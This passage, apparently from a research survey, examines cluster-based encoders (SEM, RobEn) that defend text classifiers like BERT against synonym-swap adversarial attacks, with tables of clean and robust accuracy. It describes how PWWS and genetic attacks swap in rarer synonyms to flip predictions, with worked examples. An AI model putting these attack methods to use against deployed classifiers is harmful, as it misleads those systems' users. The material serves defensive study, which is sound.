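Distance along the chain still carries some information about sentiment. Kamps and colleagues scored each adjective by whether it was fewer steps from "good" or from "bad", and the result agreed with human lists of positive and negative words for 68% of 349 adjectives. An encoder that merges the whole component loses this information, while smaller clusters keep part of it.

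*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses components without merging the words in them. For each word, it takes the K words in the same component with the most similar vectors. The classifier makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random one from its set, and returns the most common prediction. The sets can overlap, so the method does not need to divide the vocabulary into clusters. With a CNN on IMDB, clean accuracy was 88.1% for K = 100 but 67.5% for K = 1,000. These figures do not predict an encoder's accuracy, because random replacement differs from merging, but they suggest that the more distant words in a component are poor substitutes.

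### SEM's pass through the vocabulary

SEM does not compute components. It goes through the vocabulary once and gives out codes as it goes:

1. Sort the words by frequency, with the most common first. No word has a code yet.
2. Take the next word w. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. Look up its synonym list Syn(w, δ, k). If any word on the list already has a code, give w the code of the closest such word. Otherwise, make w its own code.
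4. Give the code of w to every word on the list that does not have one.
5. Return to step 2 until no words are left.

In the example, the order is a, d, b, c. The word a is first. Its only synonym, b, has no code yet, so both words get the code a. The word d is next. Its only synonym, c, has no code yet, so both get the code d. The procedure then skips b and c because they already have codes. The resulting clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}. The synonyms b and c have different codes, so swapping one for the other changes what the network receives.

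The outcome depends on the order in which the procedure visits the words. If the order were a, b, c, d, then a would again pass its code to b. The procedure would later give that code to c, because its synonym b already had it, and then to d, so all four words would share one code. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 produce one cluster and six produce {a, b} and {c, d}. Those six start with a and reach d before c, or start with d and reach a before b. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a drawing of one set of synonyms. The set gets two codes if the procedure visits the words on both sides before those in the middle, and one code if it visits the middle before the far side.

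They tested how the order affects accuracy on IMDB with four kinds of network. They visited the most common words in order of frequency and the rest in arbitrary order, varying the number of sorted words from 0 to 50,000. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy under attack was poor with a completely shuffled vocabulary, though still better than with ordinary training. It rose quickly as they sorted more words, and leveled off at about 5,000 for the CNN and the recurrent networks and 400 for BERT.

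Sorting by frequency seems to help because it tends to leave the gaps in the guarantee at rarer words. A word becomes its own code only if none of its synonyms has a code yet, and it then gives that code to all of them. Codes never change afterwards, so a representative is always in the same cluster as all its synonyms and is never a boundary word. It is also the most common word in its cluster, because all the more common words already have codes when the algorithm reaches it. In the example, the boundary words b and c make up 30% of the text, and a and d make up the other 70%.

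If b were the most common word instead, a pass in order of frequency would start with b and give its code to a and c. Later, d would get the same code through c, leaving no boundary words. A shuffled pass might start with a and d and separate b from c, making b, the most common word, a boundary word.

The procedure doesn't limit how far a cluster can extend. If frequency falls steadily along a chain, each word after the first gets its code from the word before it, and the whole chain becomes one cluster. In the example, a and d share a code if the frequencies of a, b, c and d are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not if they are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, even though the words' meanings are the same in both cases. The procedure checks that a word is close to one member of the cluster it joins, but it never compares the word with the representative that will replace it.

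Wang and colleagues do not report the sizes of SEM's clusters. Their synonym lists are similar to those of Jia and colleagues, so the underlying graph probably also has a giant component. SEM's small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the pass divides this component into many pieces. Each division separates some pairs of words that SEM's own lists treat as synonyms.

### RobEn's score for a clustering

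Jones and colleagues built RobEn for typos rather than synonyms, but it involves the same clustering problem. Their graph joins two words if they share a typo, as "at" and "aunt" do because both can become "aut". One version of RobEn gives each connected component its own code. The other searches for a clustering with a high combined score for stability and fidelity.

To apply the score to synonyms, let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w as a share of all words, and let Bπ(w) be the set of different codes among the words in its substitution set. Stability is

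Stab = −Σ ρ(w) |Bπ(w)|.

If every substitute for w has the same code as w, then |Bπ(w)| = 1. Each additional code the attacker can reach lowers the score, more so for common words. The highest possible score is −1, which a clustering reaches only if the guarantee covers every allowed swap.

Fidelity measures how much the clusters blur the differences between words. Represent each word w by a vector v(w) that has one entry per word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the entry for w and 0 everywhere else. Let μ(w) be the average of the vectors in the cluster of w, weighted by frequency. Then

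Fid = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Fidelity is highest, at 0, when each word has its own cluster. The weighting reflects how Jones and colleagues expect merging to affect training. If a common word and a rare word share a code, they expect the network to treat the code mostly like the common word, so texts with the common word suffer little. They expect merging two common words to do more damage. Merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q), which is always less than twice the frequency of the rarer word.

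The combined score, with a setting γ between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, is

Φ = γ Fid + (1 − γ) Stab.

For SEM's two clusters in the example, a and d can reach only one code each, while b and c can reach two, so Stab = −(0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = −1.3. Merging a and b lowers fidelity by 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.267, and merging c and d lowers it by 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.15, so Fid = −0.417. The table compares this clustering with the two extremes.

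| Clustering | Stab | Fid | Φ at γ = 0.3 | Φ at γ = 0.6 | Φ at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | −1 | −0.7 | **−0.91** | −0.82 | −0.73 |
| {a, b}, {c, d} | −1.3 | −0.417 | −1.035 | **−0.77** | −0.505 |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | −2.3 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.92 | **−0.23** |

Higher values are better, and the best in each column is in bold. One cluster scores highest at γ = 0.3, SEM's two clusters at γ = 0.6, and four separate words at γ = 0.9. A merge raises Φ only if (1 − γ) times the gain in stability exceeds γ times the loss of fidelity, so as γ rises, each merge eventually stops raising Φ.

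| Merge | Gain in Stab | Loss of Fid | Raises Φ if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| c with d | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.727 |
| a with b | 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.692 |
| {a, b} with {c, d} | 0.3 | 0.283 | 0.514 |

Joining the two pairs is the first merge that stops being worthwhile, because it helps only b and c, the two rarest words, and blurs the difference between a and d, the two most common. Between 0.692 and 0.727, the best clustering joins c and d but keeps a and b separate.

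Trying every clustering is possible for four words but not for a whole vocabulary, so Jones and colleagues use agglomerative clustering. The procedure starts with each word in its own cluster. At each step, it computes what Φ would be after merging each pair of clusters that have a line between them. It makes the merge that raises Φ most and stops when no merge would raise it.

With γ = 0.6, the example starts with a score of −0.92. Merging a with b would give −0.84, b with c −0.88, and c with d −0.85, so the procedure merges a with b. Next, adding c to {a, b} would give −0.80 and merging c with d would give −0.77, so it merges c with d. Merging the two pairs would lower the score to −0.82, so the procedure stops, with the same clusters as SEM. With γ = 0.3 it continues to a single cluster, and with γ = 0.9 it makes no merges. It finds the best clustering in all three cases, but this isn't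 guaranteed in larger graphs because it considers only one merge at a time.

The paper is inconsistent about whether to minimize or maximize Φ. The main text says to "approximately minimize" it, but the next paragraph describes merging clusters to increase it, and the pseudocode in the appendix accepts a merge only if Φ falls. Because Stab and Fid are defined as negative numbers, the designer must maximize Φ. Minimizing it at γ = 0.3 would leave the four words separate, so the encoder would change nothing. Minimizing it at γ = 0.9 would merge them all, although a high γ is supposed to favor fidelity. The pseudocode is correct if the signs of Stab and Fid are reversed, so that a lower Φ is better.

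### Applying the score to synonyms

Jones and colleagues never tested their claim that the framework extends easily to synonyms. Typos are usually not in the vocabulary, so RobEn has an extra rule that gives each typo the code of the most common word it could have come from. Synonyms don't need this rule because they are already in the vocabulary and have their own codes.

Choosing γ is harder. Jones and colleagues set it to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on development data for a sentiment task with typos. Merging the entire vocabulary into one cluster gives Stab = −1 and a Fid slightly above −1, so Φ is slightly above −1 whatever γ is. At γ = 0.3, if the attacker can reach more than 1.43 codes per word on average, the stability term alone is below −1, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Such a clustering scores worse than the useless one that merges every word. With up to eight or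 ten synonyms per word, any clustering that preserves many distinctions could easily exceed 1.43.

Repeated merging can't combine words from different components, but with synonyms the largest component may contain a large part of the vocabulary. The fidelity score also does little to stop large clusters from growing. Merging two words that each make up 1% of the text lowers the score by 0.01. Merging two clusters with that same frequency, each made up of 100 equally common words, lowers it by only 0.0001, because words in the same cluster already count as almost indistinguishable. If one cluster contains words of praise and the other contains words of blame, the merge could harm a sentiment classifier far more than that decrease suggests.

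The vectors in the fidelity score are also all equally far apart, so merging "good" with "bad" lowers the score as much as merging two synonyms with the same frequencies. Jones and colleagues mention that one could use word vectors instead, but chose the simpler vectors to avoid extra assumptions. Word vectors would probably be better for synonyms, because merging close synonyms would then lower the score less than merging opposites. Merging two words would lower it by pq/(p + q) times the squared distance between their vectors. For two neighbors at SEM's distance limit of 0.5, the drop would be an eighth of what it is now, while for two antonyms with vectors at a right angle it would stay the same. The designer would have to choose γ again.

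## Training on the encoded text and measuring the lost accuracy

After dividing the vocabulary into clusters, the designer chooses a code for each cluster and trains a network on texts written in those codes. The choice of codes and the training affect the classifier's accuracy but not its in-cluster invariance, which depends only on which words share a code.

### Which word should represent a cluster

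A network trained from random initial weights can use any symbol as a code. It looks up a vector for each code, and these vectors all start out random, so renaming the codes only reorders the rows of a random table. The cluster of "film", "movie" and "picture" could have the code "film" or "4071", and training would go equally well on average.

The choice of code matters with a pretrained network. BERT has already learned from a large body of text how "film" is used in a sentence, but it would have to learn how "4071" is used from the labeled examples alone. So when Jones and colleagues put RobEn in front of BERT, they used the most frequent word in each cluster as its code. SEM does the same by processing words in order of frequency.

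The most frequent word is also the choice that changes the fewest texts. Suppose that "film" appears in 30% of reviews and "flick" in 2%. If both get the code "film", the encoder rewrites at most 2% of the reviews. If both get the code "flick", it rewrites 30%. More generally, let g₀ be a network that has already learned from ordinary text, and let s be the share of texts in which the encoder changes at least one word. The encoder leaves all other texts as they were, so g₀ classifies them as before, and

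accuracy of g₀ with the encoder ≥ accuracy of g₀ without it − s.

This bound is useful for headlines and single sentences but nearly worthless for long reviews, because almost all of them contain some word that the encoder changes.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) replaces each rare word with the most common word among its GloVe neighbors and WordNet synonyms. The method detects attacks by flagging any text for which the replacement sharply lowers the classifier's confidence, but a fixed replacement table is also an encoder, since words with the same replacement get the same code. Without any retraining, the replacement changed accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by 0.0 points for a CNN, +1.0 for a recurrent network and −0.2 for RoBERTa, a variant of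 BERT. On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the changes were −1.8, −2.9 and −1.8 points. The loss may be larger on SST-2 because a single sentence usually contains fewer other clues to its label when the encoder blurs one word.

### Words outside the vocabulary

RobEn's vocabulary consists of the 100,000 most common words in a large corpus of American English, restricted to words that also have GloVe vectors. If a string is not in the vocabulary and could not be a typo of a word that is, RobEn replaces it with the symbol BERT uses for a hidden word. This is a sensible default because BERT was pretrained largely to predict hidden words from the words around them.

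A synonym attacker can also exploit unknown words. If the attacker's list for "smelly" contains "malodorous" and the encoder's vocabulary does not, the swap effectively deletes the word. Mozes and colleagues measured how much of an attack's damage comes from such words. PWWS reduced their CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 86.0% to 10.2%. Replacing only the words missing from the training vocabulary with random related words raised accuracy to 27.4%. Replacing rare words in general with their most common synonyms raised it to 70.2%. Both figures are optimistic because the attacker did not know about either replacement, but they suggest that rare words do more harm than unknown ones.

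The encoder's vocabulary can include words that never occur in the training texts. If such a word shares a cluster with a common synonym, the network treats it as that synonym. An ordinary network with one vector per word cannot do this, because it learns nothing about words missing from its training data.

### Training the network

The training itself is ordinary. The designer encodes every training text with the fixed table and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the usual total error,

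Σᵢ loss(g(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)), yᵢ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the words of the i-th training text and yᵢ is its label. The same table encodes every text that the classifier receives later. A cluster's words pool their examples. If "excellent" occurs 900 times in the training data and "superb" 40 times, the network gets 940 examples of one code.

Training on the encoded text takes much less computing time than adversarial training, the usual alternative, in which the designer attacks the training texts and adds the altered versions to the data. *Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019), an early version of the SEM paper, reports that a genetic attack takes 35 to 45 minutes per text and an improved version takes 6 to 10. At 6 minutes each, altering all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take 104 days on one machine. Wang and colleagues therefore used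 the faster PWWS attack for their comparison and altered only 10% of the training set.

Experiments with images suggest that putting an encoder in front of a trained network without further training can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded the colors of images before classification, much as a synonym encoder replaces synonyms with one word. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, rounding to two levels per color channel lowered a trained network's accuracy from 95.0% to 38.3%, and further training on the rounded images raised it to 80.4%. With eight levels, accuracy was 83.7% before further training and 92.3% after it.

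This matters for large language models, which often classify texts by following written instructions, without training on the task. Such a model would receive encoded text without having been trained on it, just as the finished image network received rounded colors. Wang and colleagues and Jones and colleagues trained all their networks on encoded text and tested none larger than BERT. Their accuracy losses therefore cannot be used to estimate the loss for a large language model that works from instructions, though they may be a better guide for one fine-tuned on encoded text.

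### Why the common words should go first

SEM's accuracy under attack was poor when the pass visited the vocabulary in random order. Sorting the 5,000 most common words, or 400 for BERT, recovered nearly all of the benefit. Order matters because an attacker chooses which words to swap and can swap many in the same text, so splitting a set of synonyms between two codes can weaken the defense. In the early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues expected order to matter little, arguing that replacing an arbitrary word with a synonym usually leaves the prediction unchanged. They also suggested that the randomness might make the defense harder to attack.

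Sorting helps because attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues found that, in IMDB reviews, PWWS typically replaced a word with one about 7 times rarer, and a genetic attack with one about 12 times rarer. These figures exclude inserted words that never occur in the training data. In one of their examples, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive, with 99.9% confidence, to negative, with 56.3%.

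Mozes and colleagues describe the shift to rarer words as a tendency of the attacks, but their baseline suggests that it comes mostly from the synonym lists. When they replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms, the new words were about 25 times rarer, a larger gap than for either attack. Most words in a text are more common than most of their listed synonyms, so almost any swap introduces a rarer word.

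Sorting by frequency protects the words these swaps start from, because it makes many common words representatives, and representatives are never boundary words. Sorting the rest of the vocabulary adds little, probably because a few thousand words make up most of any English text.

When Mozes and colleagues allowed only swaps between equally common words, the attacks became much weaker, because few candidates remained. SEM's boundary words are mostly rarer, so an attacker has to find them in the text before a swap can have any effect.

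### How much clean accuracy SEM and RobEn lose

The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks and networks with SEM on unaltered texts, as reported in the early version of the paper. AG News has four categories, and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, has ten.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | SEM | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 88.7% | 86.8% | 1.9 |
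| IMDB | LSTM (recurrent) | 87.3% | 86.8% | 0.5 |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 88.2% | 87.6% | 0.6 |
| AG News | CNN | 91.7% | 88.7% | 3.0 |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.8% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| AG News | Bidirectional LSTM | 91.9% | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 68.4% | 65.8% | 2.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 71.6% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 72.3% | 70.2% | 2.1 |

The conference version adds BERT, whose accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.3% with ordinary training to 89.5% with SEM. Wang and colleagues describe SEM's accuracy as very close to that of ordinary training. The difference is only 2.8 percentage points, but BERT with SEM misclassified 10.5% of the reviews instead of 7.7%, an increase of over a third. A designer who expects few attacks may not want to accept that loss.

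RobEn lost much more accuracy, but its clusters protect against typos, not synonym swaps, so its losses are not a guide to how much accuracy a synonym encoder would lose. Jones and colleagues trained BERT on six language tasks, using the same encoder for all six. The table gives clean accuracy for ordinary BERT, RobEn with the clusters that balance stability and fidelity, and RobEn with one code per connected component.

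| Task | What the classifier decides | BERT | RobEn, balanced clusters | RobEn, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a review is positive | 93.8% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 87.7% | 83.8% | 79.9% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 91.3% | 85.0% | 84.2% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither | 84.6% | 69.1% | 65.7% |
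| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.6% | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 71.1% | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| Average | | 86.2% | 76.1% | 72.7% |

Typo encoders lose some accuracy because they can merge unrelated words. For example, "at" and "aunt" can share a typo, so a typo encoder may merge them. A synonym encoder mostly merges words with related meanings.

The accuracy loss also depends on the task. With balanced clusters, accuracy fell least on the two paraphrase tasks, by 3.9 and 6.3 points. Words shared by two sentences still match after encoding, and shared words are a strong clue to whether the sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy on MNLI fell by 15.5 points. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another often depends on the exact relation between two different words, such as "some" and "all", and giving both words the same code can erase that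 relation. With one code per component, the RTE classifier did little better than guessing between its two answers.

SEM's tests covered only sentiment and topic classification, where many words in a text point to the same label. Its accuracy losses of one to three points may not carry over to a task such as MNLI, even if the clusters contain only true synonyms.

### How large the clusters should be

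Wang and colleagues varied the distance limit δ from 0 to 1.2 and the list length k from 5 to 15, and measured the accuracy of three networks on IMDB. Clean accuracy fell only slightly as either setting increased. With δ = 0, the encoder merged nothing and accuracy under attack was lowest. That accuracy rose quickly to a peak at δ = 0.5 and then declined slowly. With k = 5, SEM already did better than adversarial training. Accuracy under attack peaked at k = 10, then fell a little and leveled off.

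The rise and the decline reflect the two errors that Wang and colleagues were trying to balance: missing real synonyms and merging words that are not synonyms. In describing these tests, they don't state whether the attackers' lists changed along with the encoder's. If the attackers kept the limits 0.5 and 10 throughout, the peak would partly reflect a match between the encoder's lists and theirs, and would not show that these limits are best against an attacker with a different list.

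Jones and colleagues ran the corresponding test for typos on SST-2 by varying γ, the weight that RobEn's score puts on fidelity. The clusters shrink as γ rises, from one code per component at γ = 0 to one code per word at γ = 1. Clean accuracy rises with γ, and so does the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy first increases and then decreases.

Splitting the first few clusters is worthwhile. In Jones and colleagues' example, "at" and "about" share no typo and fall in the same component only through rarer words such as "abet". Giving them separate codes restores a distinction between two very common words and exposes to attack only sentences that contain one of the rarer words. Later splits separate common words that do share typos, so they expose many more sentences, and the distinctions they restore help the network less.

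The number of encodings an attacker can reach grows exponentially with the number of words they can move between codes. If an attacker can move each of three words between two codes, the sentence has 2³ = 8 reachable encodings, and with six such words it has 64. The classifier must be right on all 64 for the sentence to count toward robust accuracy, but only on the original encoding for it to count toward clean accuracy.

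Averaged over the six tasks, switching from components to balanced clusters raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The gap between clean and robust accuracy widened from 2.7 to 4.8 points, so robust accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The paper's text gives the clean gain as 2.8 points, but that is the gain in accuracy under attack. Jones and colleagues tuned γ on SST-2 alone and used the same clusters for all six tasks. A task that depends more on exact wording, such as MNLI, might do better with smaller clusters.

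### Merges that affect the label

Wang and colleagues base their argument that merging synonyms does little harm on a test with AG News stories, in which replacing a random 10% of the words lowered a CNN's accuracy by 2.4 points. But the loss depends heavily on which words change. When they ran the genetic attack on AG News, it replaced about as many words, 10.3% on average, and lowered an ordinary CNN's accuracy by 67.6 points, from 91.7% to 24.1%.

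Mozes and colleagues found the same contrast on IMDB. Replacing random words with random WordNet synonyms reduced their CNN's accuracy from 86.0% to 73.0%. Replacing random words with the most damaging synonym for each reduced it to 14.0%.

Neither comparison directly measures how much accuracy an encoder loses. An attacker picks the most damaging words for each text and targets a network that is already trained, while an encoder makes the same replacements in every text and its network trains on the result. An encoder hurts accuracy when it merges two words that point to different labels.

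For example, suppose again that each text is a single word. The words a (40% of texts) and b (20%) are always positive, and c (10%) and d (30%) are always negative. Merging two words forces the classifier to give them the same label, so it misclassifies the rarer one if their labels differ. The last column of the table gives the loss of fidelity in RobEn's score.

| Merge | Labels | Clean accuracy lost | Loss of fidelity |
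|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | Same | 0 points | 0.267 |
| c with d | Same | 0 points | 0.150 |
| b with c | Different | 10 points | 0.133 |
| a with d | Different | 30 points | 0.343 |

By the fidelity score, merging b with c is the mildest of the four merges, but it lowers accuracy by 10 points, while two of the others don't lower it at all. A designer could instead check how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, and avoid merging words whose label frequencies differ sharply. The encoder would then serve only one task, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted a single encoder that anyone could reuse.

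Merges like that of b with c are likely in practice. In one example from the early SEM paper, the genetic attack changed "warm and enjoyable experience" in a review to "tepid and enjoyable experience". The attack takes its substitutes from the same kind of list that SEM uses for its clusters, so "warm" and "tepid" may well share a code, though few reviewers would use "tepid" to praise a film.

A test with readers suggests how often such swaps matter. Wang and colleagues asked 35 volunteers to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative, with five people per review. The volunteers were right on 93.7% of the original reviews and on 88.0% to 89.3% of those altered by the two genetic attacks. The drop of roughly five points may come partly from awkward wording, but some of the altered reviews probably no longer expressed their original opinion. A classifier that ignores every allowed swap will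 label those reviews wrongly.

### Ignoring changes that alter the meaning

Work on robustness usually concerns classifiers that react to changes they should ignore. The opposite error, ignoring a change that alters the correct label, is called excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defenses against the first error can cause the second.

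Tramèr and colleagues' main experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. One defense was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.4. Within that same limit, they turned digits into different digits, for example by removing part of a stroke, and asked people to label the results.

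On 100 automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same prediction on images whose true label had changed.

Definitions of robust accuracy, including the one for synonyms, have the same flaw. If an allowed swap changes the true label, they still require the original label, so the classifier must misclassify the altered text to count as robust. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack have this flaw too.

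Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a measure, which they call a distance aligned with the true labels, every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. One labeled example from each category would then be enough to classify any new input, because the example with the right label would always be the closest.

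The proof concerns distances between whole inputs, but the same problem applies to synonym lists. To allow only swaps that never change the label, the designer would have to know how every sentence would read after each swap, and a fixed list of word pairs doesn't take the sentence into account.

Tramèr and colleagues also explain why clean accuracy can stay high while this happens. Test images resemble training images, and neither set contains digits halfway between a 3 and a 5, so a classifier can do well using clues that are reliable only in that dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but is presumably of little use for identifying digits in general. Similarly, a classifier can do well on reviews without distinguishing "warm" from "tepid", as long as most reviews contain other clues.

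Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this for words. They trained BERT with SAFER's random synonym replacement, not with a cluster encoder, and then attacked it with synonym swaps, which succeeded if the prediction changed, and antonym swaps, which replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in the first question only. A BERT classifier still classified the pair as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

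The table compares ordinary BERT with BERT trained on random synonyms. SNLI is another dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → SAFER | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.0% → 83.8% | 36.6% → 10.6% | 57.5% → 63.3% |
| QQP | 90.8% → 90.9% | 21.2% → 4.8% | 44.9% → 50.1% |
| MRPC | 85.4% → 85.6% | 8.2% → 3.2% | 67.8% → 77.2% |
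| SNLI | 90.8% → 90.0% | 27.5% → 4.2% | 69.9% → 72.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have shown that the classifier had become worse at noticing antonyms. The increases are modest, between 2 and 10 points, and the ordinary networks were already poor at noticing antonyms. Some of the counted successes are also correct predictions, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, changing "great" weather to "bad" doesn't affect whether the speaker proposes outdoor activities.

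Their explanation is that the training moves synonyms and antonyms together, because the distance between word vectors does not match the difference in meaning. Their choice of vectors may have made this worse. They describe their synonym lists as nearest neighbors in GloVe and do not mention counter-fitting, so the lists may have included antonyms. The training would then have directly taught the network to ignore some antonym swaps.

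Another result suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. Chen and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training that attacks the network instead of replacing words at random. On MNLI, it reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 21.7%, while the rate for antonym attacks barely changed, from 57.5% to 56.5%. On QQP, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. The paper describes both defenses as more vulnerable to antonyms, but its BERT results support this only for SAFER.

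As a remedy, Chen and colleagues train the network to place a sentence close to versions of it with synonyms swapped in and far from versions with antonyms swapped in. On MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks to 34.3%, but synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, more than twice as often as with SAFER.

If a cluster encoder gives two antonyms the same code, swapping them never changes the prediction, so an antonym attack that uses them always succeeds. If their codes differ, ordinary training does not push the network to treat them alike, so an encoder may avoid the broader effect that Chen and colleagues found with SAFER, though their experiments did not include one. The designer can also check for shared codes in advance by counting how many of WordNet's antonym pairs have them, whereas a network that has learned to ignore random replacements has no such list to check.

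### When merging inputs works

Rounding colors shows more clearly when merging can succeed, because the distance between two colors is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues, who studied pixel rounding, treat it as clustering. They want codes that are far enough apart that a small change cannot move a pixel from one code to another (stability), and that still allow a classifier to be accurate (fidelity).

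One of their methods for choosing the codes resembles SEM's pass through the vocabulary. The method takes the most common color as a code, removes all colors within distance r of it, and repeats. Each pixel then gets the nearest code.

This works if the colors form well-separated groups. In an idealized model that Chen and colleagues analyze, the true codes are at least Γ apart, and every pixel is within Γ/8 of its own code. Let the attacker move a pixel by up to ε, and suppose for simplicity that the designer knows the true codes. After the attack, the pixel is at most Γ/8 + ε from its own code, and at least Γ − (Γ/8 + ε) from any other. It keeps its code as long as the first distance is smaller than the second, which means

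Γ/8 + ε < Γ/2, or ε < 3Γ/8.

MNIST comes close to this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With codes at 0 and 1, Γ is 1 and the attacker can move a pixel by up to 0.375 without effect. Chen and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 0% under attack. After they rounded the pixels to two levels and trained the network further, it scored 99.1% on unaltered digits and 80.9% under attack. The attack probably still lowered accuracy because the edges of pen strokes are gray, and a change of 0.3 can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the midpoint.

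CIFAR-10 photographs have no such gaps between colors. The attacker could change each color value by only 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, far less than for MNIST, but the ordinary network's accuracy still fell to 4.2%. Rounding to eight levels and retraining raised this to 28.1%. Using two levels raised it to 46.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 15 points. Choosing 300 codes to fit the colors in the data gave 94.4% on unaltered images but only 20.5% under attack. Keeping accuracy high on unaltered images requires many small clusters packed closely together, which leaves many pixels near the edge of a cluster.

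Some kinds of word changes do leave natural gaps between clusters. Jones and colleagues considered an attacker who scrambles the letters inside a word but keeps the first and last in place. The encoder can use the first letter, the last letter and the set of letters between them as the code, so scrambling never moves a word to another cluster. BERT's average clean accuracy over the six tasks fell from 86.2% to 81.4% with this encoding. Accuracy under attack was also 81.4%, because the attacker could not change any prediction. Ordinary BERT scored 15.7% under a search attack that scrambled letters in this way. The clusters merge a few real words, such as "united" and "untied", but most contain only one.

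A cluster of synonyms has a gap around it only if it consists of whole components of the synonym graph, and the largest component is far too big to merge. SEM's clusters probably split that component, so many words lie near a cluster boundary, as many pixels do in CIFAR-10 photographs.

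## Working out what is guaranteed for a given input

When a clustering puts some synonyms in different clusters, its guarantee has gaps only for texts that contain a boundary word, meaning a word with a synonym in another cluster. The designer can therefore work out what is guaranteed one text at a time, starting with the codes of each word's substitutes.

If a text has no boundary words, every allowed swap stays within a cluster and leaves the prediction unchanged, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy on such texts. Checking for boundary words takes one table lookup per word and no extra runs of the network.

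In the four-word chain, a–b, b–c and c–d are synonyms, and SEM's clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}. The text "a a d" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants, and SEM maps them all to "a a d".

### Listing the reachable encodings

The text "b a c" has two boundary words, b and c. An attacker can keep b or replace it with a or c, keep a or replace it with b, and keep c or replace it with b or d, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 variants. The first word can be encoded only as a or d, the second only as a, and the third only as a or d, so the 18 variants have just 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 encodings.

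| Encoding | Number of variants | Example | Fewest swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a d | 8 | b a c (unaltered) | 0 |
| a a a | 4 | b a b | 1 |
| d a d | 4 | c a c | 1 |
| d a a | 2 | c a b | 2 |

These are the text's reachable encodings. In general, let Bπ(w) again be the set of codes among the allowed substitutes for w. The attacker chooses each word separately and the encoder codes each word separately, so the reachable encodings are all the sequences that take one code from Bπ(xᵢ) at each position i. Their number is

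|Bπ(x₁)| × |Bπ(x₂)| × … × |Bπ(xₙ)|.

The designer runs the network g on each encoding in the list. The classifier is right on every variant if and only if g is right on every encoding, because the list contains the encoding of every variant and the attacker can produce every encoding in it.

Suppose the correct label of "b a c" is positive, and g outputs "positive" when at least two of the three codes are a. Then g is right on three of the encodings and wrong on "d a d". The text doesn't count toward robust accuracy, because the variant "c a c" in the table has the encoding "d a d" and fools the classifier. If g output "positive" when at least one code was a, it would be right on all four encodings, and the text would count toward robust accuracy despite its two boundary words.

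Ye and colleagues point out that certifying a classifier requires examining every candidate sentence unless more is known about the classifier's structure. An encoder provides such structure, because the classifier needs to run only once for each group of candidates with the same encoding.

The list can also use the language-model check of Jia and colleagues, because under their rules the attacker's choices at different positions stay independent. The encoder can't use this check. For example, suppose the check rejects "urge" in "I highly recommend it", and "urge" is the only substitute for "recommend" with a different code. Then "recommend" is not a boundary word in that sentence and adds nothing to the list.

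### How quickly the list grows

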